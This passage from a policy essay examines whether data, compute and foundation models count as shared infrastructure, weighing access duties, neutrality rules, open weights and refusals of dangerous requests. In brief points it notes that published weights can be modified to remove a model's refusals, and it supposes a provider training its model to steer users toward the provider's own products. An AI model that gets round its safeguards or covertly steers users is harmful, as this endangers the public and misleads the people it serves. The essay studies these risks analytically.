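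Other writers doubt that data gives anyone lasting power. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues that critics wrongly treat data as a uniform commodity, and that owning a lot of it does not by itself justify regulation. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* adds that developers can choose among many open and commercial datasets. These arguments count against the claim that data alone decides who wins, but they only partly answer Bietti's claim, which is about data combined with other resources.

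Frischmann's case for access does not rest on market power, so this dispute matters less to it than Bietti's point about context. That point casts doubt on whether some data has enough different uses to count as infrastructure. An encyclopedia clearly does. A log of what people clicked in one shopping app may be very valuable to the app's owner and of little value to anyone else. If so, it is a private input, like the road that serves only a few factories.

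### Where the data comes from

Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?* (2026), accepts that data is nonrival and that access duties can deal with part of the problem. But she objects that public utility thinking offers little guidance on where a resource's inputs come from or how its owner configures it. A regulator can make a power company serve every household at a fair price, whether the electricity comes from coal or wind. Utility law largely left the choice of energy source to the companies, and environmental law had to limit the pollution.

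Cohen sees the same pattern in AI. Models present invented information as fact and sometimes produce antisocial material, and she traces both faults to data from platforms designed to hold people's attention. Giving every developer access to that data would spread the faults. She would require developers to disclose where their data came from and how they structured it. She would also bar training on paid promotion, the output of coordinated fake accounts, and records of how users engage with platforms.

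Her legal argument seems stronger than her diagnosis. A model can invent facts even if it has learned only from careful writing, so better data would probably make invented facts less common but not eliminate them. But she is right that use can damage a nonrival resource. If AI-generated text fills the web, later datasets may get worse, even though training on a page doesn't use it up. Researchers disagree about how serious that risk is.

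Cohen criticizes public utility law, not Frischmann, whose book she cites to support the idea that intangible resources can be infrastructure. But his theory has part of the same gap. It covers configuration, since his worry about network owners applies equally to a platform that collects data to sell advertising. He says much less about sourcing, because his theory starts from what people do with a resource. AI developers often take text from people who have never heard of the dataset and so have no chance to refuse, unlike a quarry that sells gravel to a road builder.

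The figure of 310 leaves those people out. Suppose the dataset contains personal details and the advertiser's use of them does 130 worth of harm to the people concerned. Serving all three users would then produce a net value of 180, while excluding the advertiser would produce 210, so a rule that ignores what users do with the data gives the worse result. Frischmann partly answers this by accepting strict rules for hazardous cargo on open highways, but somebody must first decide which uses of data are hazardous.

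Frischmann later worked with Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg, two other law professors, to develop the governing knowledge commons framework, a method for studying how communities share information. It adapts Ostrom's work on shared natural resources such as fisheries, which exist before anyone makes rules for them. People often create a knowledge resource through the same arrangement by which they share it, so researchers who use the framework ask who contributes, who may use the result, who makes the rules and what happens as those rules change.

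Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues (2026), in *Governing the Digital Commons*, introduce a study of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt after customers had given it their data under one set of conditions. The researchers concluded that privacy depended heavily on how the data was governed over time, not just on the terms under which the company had collected it. Examining only who had access to the data would have missed much of this.

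The framework is more useful for description than for advice. Applied to Wikipedia, it would direct attention to the volunteers, the right to fork and the Foundation's power to negotiate with Microsoft, but it doesn't specify how much Microsoft should pay. It also fits an organised community better than a dataset scraped from millions of websites, whose authors have no shared rules and no forum for agreeing on them.

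### Consent and payment

For many of those authors, open access means that somebody else takes their work and earns money from it. Huang and Siddarth describe artists who found that image models imitated their work in ways they found invasive, and a site, DeviantArt, that used its members' pictures for training unless they opted out. Publishers have a further economic complaint. A newspaper pays reporters before there is anything to copy, and if a chatbot gives readers the substance of its articles, the newspaper may lose the income that paid for them. Free copying makes good use of existing articles but may reduce the number of new ones.

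People who appear in data may have no commercial interest in it. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) describes how developers used openly shared photographs of people to train facial recognition systems. The photographers had chosen to share the pictures, but the people in them may not have agreed.

Tarkowski and Warso also give the main reply to these objections. When good data is scarce, companies that own or can afford to buy large collections gain an advantage over researchers and small firms. But they do not think openness is enough, because the firms with the most computing power and customers are best placed to profit from what others give away. Cohen also doubts that licensing would improve the data, since much of the poor material online is also under copyright. She expects licensing rules to encourage workarounds that maintain the supply of bulk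 content.

Tarkowski and Warso propose that how open a dataset is should depend on the data. Wikipedia can be open to all. UK Biobank, which holds health information, makes it available for research meant to improve public health, and HathiTrust lets researchers analyse its library collections by computer without opening the books for general reading. Restricting access by purpose loses some of the neutrality that Frischmann values. That seems justified for medical records, especially as there are few enough applicants to check.

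Checking each person's consent is much harder for text from the whole web. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues for moving from individual rights over data towards democratic institutions that decide how to use it. Huang and Siddarth suggest that model developers give back to the commons as a whole, for example by contributing high-quality data, which would avoid having to trace every author. That could help sustain a project like Wikipedia, but it would do little for a novelist whose sales had fallen.

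## Foundation models as shared infrastructure

A foundation model shares some features with data and some with compute. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, are a file, so a developer can give copies to the advertiser, the start-up and the public health team and still have the original. But each answer takes chip time to generate, and when chips are scarce some users go without, even if they all have the weights.

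Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that foundation models and the compute behind them should be public infrastructure, and describes them as "rival in production, non-rival in inference". Production is rival because chips that are training one model cannot train another at the same time. But only the model's weights are fully nonrival. Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, is at best partially nonrival, because a provider can serve many people at once only until its chips are busy. When Anthropic promised in 2026 to support its Claude models inside the coding tool Cursor, it offered more compute, according to the website The State of AI.

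A model's weights resemble basic research, which Frischmann counts as intellectual infrastructure, while running them as a service is more like operating a telephone network. A developer can release weights much as a scientist publishes results, and the law can require a provider to serve everyone on equal terms, as it has long required of telephone companies. Lovén warns that open weights without public compute leave control with whoever owns the chips. Public compute that runs only closed models has a similar problem, since whoever manages the compute controls access.

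### Releasing the weights

People with a copy of the weights can study the model, adapt it to a language or task that its developer ignored, and run it without sending their data to anyone. Many of them publish what they make, so others benefit too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 count by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many may be trivial or unused, but nobody could have picked out the useful ones in advance. Frischmann and Benkler both base much of their case for open access on that kind of uncertainty.

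Vipra and Korinek observed in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that open models lagged behind the most powerful commercial ones at the time. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by some months. This gap probably matters little to a public health team sorting case reports, but it matters more to a start-up whose competitors use the best model available.

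A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it can keep its next model closed. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. In 2024, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj had suggested in *Old Moats for New Models* that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against its rivals. They were thinking of Meta, and they already doubted that its commitment to openness would last.

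Developers can earn some money from open models. Alibaba, for example, charges companies a fee to host and run Qwen for them. But if the licence lets other cloud companies host the same weights, they can undercut the developer because they have no training costs to recover. A developer of open models may therefore need another reason to pay for training, such as attracting scarce talent or improving other products it sells.

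Closed developers face a milder version of this problem. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Vipra and Korinek mention an early example, the open model Alpaca. American companies have since accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale, which the American companies see as free riding because the rival gets much of the benefit of an expensive model without sharing its cost.

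The leading developers' complaint about distillation has some force, because a company has less reason to build its next model if it expects rivals to copy it cheaply. But on Frischmann's theory an uncompensated benefit is not automatically a problem, because an owner only needs enough revenue to justify building the resource, which may be far less than the value the resource creates. The leading developers have kept investing heavily despite distillation. They also trained their own models on many authors' text without paying them, which makes their objection somewhat awkward.

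Xu and colleagues use an economic model to show how requiring AI developers to be more open might backfire. In it, a developer sells access to a company that builds an application. The company gradually learns how to get good results from that developer's model, which makes switching to a rival less attractive. If this learning is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first and makes its money later. But if the law makes the developer publish information and tools that also help the company adopt a rival's model, the developer no longer expects to keep its customer. It therefore charges a high fee straight away, and the company invests less in its application. This early loss can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching, which the researchers call an openness trap.

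The trap can disappear if the company's experience is also useful with other models. The argument also depends on the developer being able to keep charging for access, so it applies better to disclosure rules than to weights that anyone can download and run.

### The Public Goods Index

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, tried to measure how far models resemble public goods. Their Public Goods Index is the unweighted average of three scores between 0 and 1. The nonrivalry score is meant to be high when a model has plenty of capacity and few users competing for it. The access score depends on licences and prices. The net spillover score weighs citations and downloads against the risk of misuse, bias and environmental cost.

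| Model | Nonrivalry | Access | Net spillovers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

The two open-weight families score highest, but the scores are much less precise than their three decimal places suggest. Zhang and Zhang assumed the maximum capacity for four of the five models. They also counted downloads of open models as congestion, although downloading Qwen does not slow it down for anyone else. Qwen got a load score of zero with 40 million downloads, while Gemini got 0.75 with 400 million monthly visits. If Qwen had Llama's nonrivalry score, its index would be 0.867 and it would rank first.

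The equal weights also affect the results. If nonrivalry has a weight of 0.5, access 0.2 and spillovers 0.3, Claude scores about 0.65 and Qwen 0.53. Zhang and Zhang report that the open models kept the top two places in over 95 per cent of random weightings between 0.2 and 0.5. A rough calculation from their published scores gives a figure nearer 80 or 85 per cent.

The spillover score is the one that matters for Frischmann's theory, and it is probably the weakest. Citations and downloads show that people are paying attention to a model, but not how much third parties gain from what its users make. The theory has always lacked a measure of that gain.

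### A duty to serve everyone on equal terms

The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Vipra and Korinek gave an early argument for regulating such providers. Training a leading model costs a great deal and each use costs little, so a large provider has lower average costs than a small one. They expected this to push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

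They also thought foundation models could become an input to most of the economy, and anyone who lost access would then be at a serious disadvantage. They compared this with losing access to electricity, and suggested that regulators might have to require the leading developers to offer reasonable prices, good quality and equal access. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier and saw less need to intervene there.

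A few firms dominate the market in 2026. Anthropic has 40 per cent of model API revenue, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent, according to Menlo Ventures figures cited in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*.

In *AI as a Public Utility*, the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) explains that lawmakers never had a strict test for what counts as a utility, but that most utilities share some features. They are inputs to many other activities, they usually provide services that customers cannot resell, and something limits competition between them, such as high fixed costs or difficulty switching. He asks which layers of the AI industry need regulation and which legal tools suit each one.

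His colleagues have proposed tools for particular layers. For cloud computing, Asad Ramzanali recommends separating the business from others that depend on it, treating customers neutrally, and making different companies' systems work together, according to a summary in Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. For models, *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule like network neutrality. Providers could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality, as Vanderbilt Law School explains in *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”*.

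In December 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed separating AI infrastructure from AI systems, on the model of the Glass-Steagall Act, which split commercial from investment banking. Her framework would also require federal charters and safety testing (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Vipra and Korinek had mentioned the same precedent in 2023, but only as a last resort.

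The neutrality proposal responds to a conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell applications that compete with those of their customers, and each major provider's policies allow it to disconnect a competing developer, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice.

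Sitaraman's first feature of utilities, that they are inputs to other activities, is close to Frischmann's definition of infrastructure. The goals Sitaraman lists for utility law also include universal access and support for democracy. But the case for neutrality depends mainly on market power, and the users it helps are not the ones who matter most to Frischmann. If the start-up in the example competed with the provider's own application, a neutrality rule would protect the start-up's access and the 60 of social value it creates. As with compute, the rule would not help the public health team if the team could not afford the price charged to everyone. Frischmann's argument gives a reason to help the team even in a competitive market, perhaps through a subsidy or an open model that it can run cheaply.

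Some people think that competition between developers makes access duties unnecessary. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* (2024), David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, compared AI with telephones. He pointed out that several mobile networks compete despite enormous fixed costs, and he credited their regular upgrades to competition, not to rules that made them share facilities. Cursor's experience in 2026 is some evidence for his view, because Anthropic offered it more support after OpenAI cut it off.

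But Lawrence's history shows why competition between networks may not be enough. The Bell System, which dominated American telephone service, stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. Regulators began to remove that restriction in 1968, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. New products followed, including the answering machine and the computer modem. Lawrence thought standard connections could similarly help application developers even if only a few companies made the underlying models.

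Competition among providers protects a customer who can switch quickly to a comparable model. It protects a company less if that company has spent a year adapting its product to one model. A neutrality rule for the few largest providers therefore seems reasonable, though as a remedy for market power and not for missing spillovers.

### Dangerous uses and selected users

Commons management means providing access regardless of who the user is or what the use is. AI developers often cannot provide access this way. They refuse some requests because the answers could be dangerous, and they release some models only to selected users. Lawrence gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to build a biological weapon. Suppose serving three users with a model produces a gain of 310, and a fourth user is an attacker who would do 500 worth of harm with it. Serving all four would produce a loss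 of 190.

Equal access is compatible in principle with refusing dangerous uses. Frischmann allows strict rules on hazardous cargo, which apply to every truck that carries it, whoever owns the truck. A model provider can likewise refuse to help anyone build a weapon. The neutrality proposal also permits such refusals, because it forbids only unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similar customers.

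The principle is harder to apply to a model, because the public health team and the attacker may ask exactly the same question about how a virus spreads. If the provider refuses both, the attacker does no harm but the total value falls to 160. To help only the health team, the provider has to know who is asking, so a rule about uses becomes a rule about users. The provider could reduce the unfairness by publishing the same requirements for everyone, much as truck drivers need a licence to carry dangerous goods, but that would still exclude some harmless people who lack the right credentials.

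The provider may also have commercial reasons to refuse a customer. The State of AI reports that an OpenAI executive gave trust as the reason for cutting off Cursor in 2026. That may well be true, but OpenAI sells its own coding tools, and an outsider can't easily tell a justified concern about a customer from a wish to weaken a competitor. The same problem would arise if a provider refused a rival on safety grounds.

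Governments usually write the rules for hazardous cargo, and a highway's owner rarely runs a trucking firm that would benefit from them. Frischmann's allowance could work for AI services if somebody independent at least reviewed the restrictions. It works much less well for open weights. As Lawrence notes, people can modify published weights to make the model do what a closed one would refuse to do. The developer has to judge the danger before release, for every possible user at once, and cannot reverse the decision. As a compromise, developers could release weaker models and keep the most dangerous capabilities behind a service that can screen its users. The public health team could probably do most of its work with a weaker model.

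### What providers can see

A provider that screens for dangerous requests has to examine what its customers are doing, and Frischmann worries about this kind of knowledge. In his comment on the casebook, he values network neutrality partly because it limits the power that broadband companies gain from it, and he expects the same argument to come up again for "smart" cities and transport systems. He advises readers to put "supposedly" before "smart" and ask who gains the information and for what purpose.

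The concern is greater for AI models. A provider can see which applications succeed, as Kshirsagar warned, and its model also writes the answers that those applications deliver. Lawrence calls telephone networks passive pipes by comparison. A provider could give every customer identical access and still train its model to recommend the provider's own products. This is a version of Cohen's objection that access duties let the owner of a resource decide how it is designed.

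This also means that models fit Frischmann's definition less well than they first appear to. He describes infrastructure as providing basic capabilities while users decide what to do with them. An electricity grid has no influence on what people write with the computers it powers. A foundation model supports as wide a range of uses, but it affects the content of what its users produce.

One response comes from a later paper, *Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023), which uses the term for a boundary that deliberately makes something harder so that people can set and enforce rules there. In anonymous grading, for example, the registrar knows which student has which exam number but the professor sees only the numbers, which keeps the professor from favouring anyone. The paper also describes APIs as seams, because an API lets outsiders build on a service through a defined connection. It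 notes that Twitter withdrew access from some popular applications and that Reddit raised its fees, and suggests that regulators might stop companies from withdrawing connections they have made public.

Frischmann and Ohm do not set out to apply the 2012 theory to foundation models, and neither does Frischmann's comment on the casebook. Frischmann discusses AI directly in Speculative Friction's interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, but as a tool, not as infrastructure. He wants designers to add pauses that give people time to think, for example when doctors use AI to take notes, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat AI systems as partners.

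The idea of seams extends to model providers. A company could keep the staff who check for dangerous requests apart from the staff who design and sell its applications, and let an outside auditor confirm that customer data does not pass between them. The advertising company DoubleClick set a precedent in 2002, when it promised several state attorneys general that it would keep different clients' data separate. Such a barrier would let a provider look for attackers while making it harder for the provider to copy a successful start-up. It would not stop the provider from steering the model's answers, and Frischmann cautions that network neutrality works at only one seam and is not sufficient.

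People who run open weights on their own machines avoid the provider's surveillance. They can also change the model if they think its answers are biased. This privacy and control help the attacker as well as the public health team.
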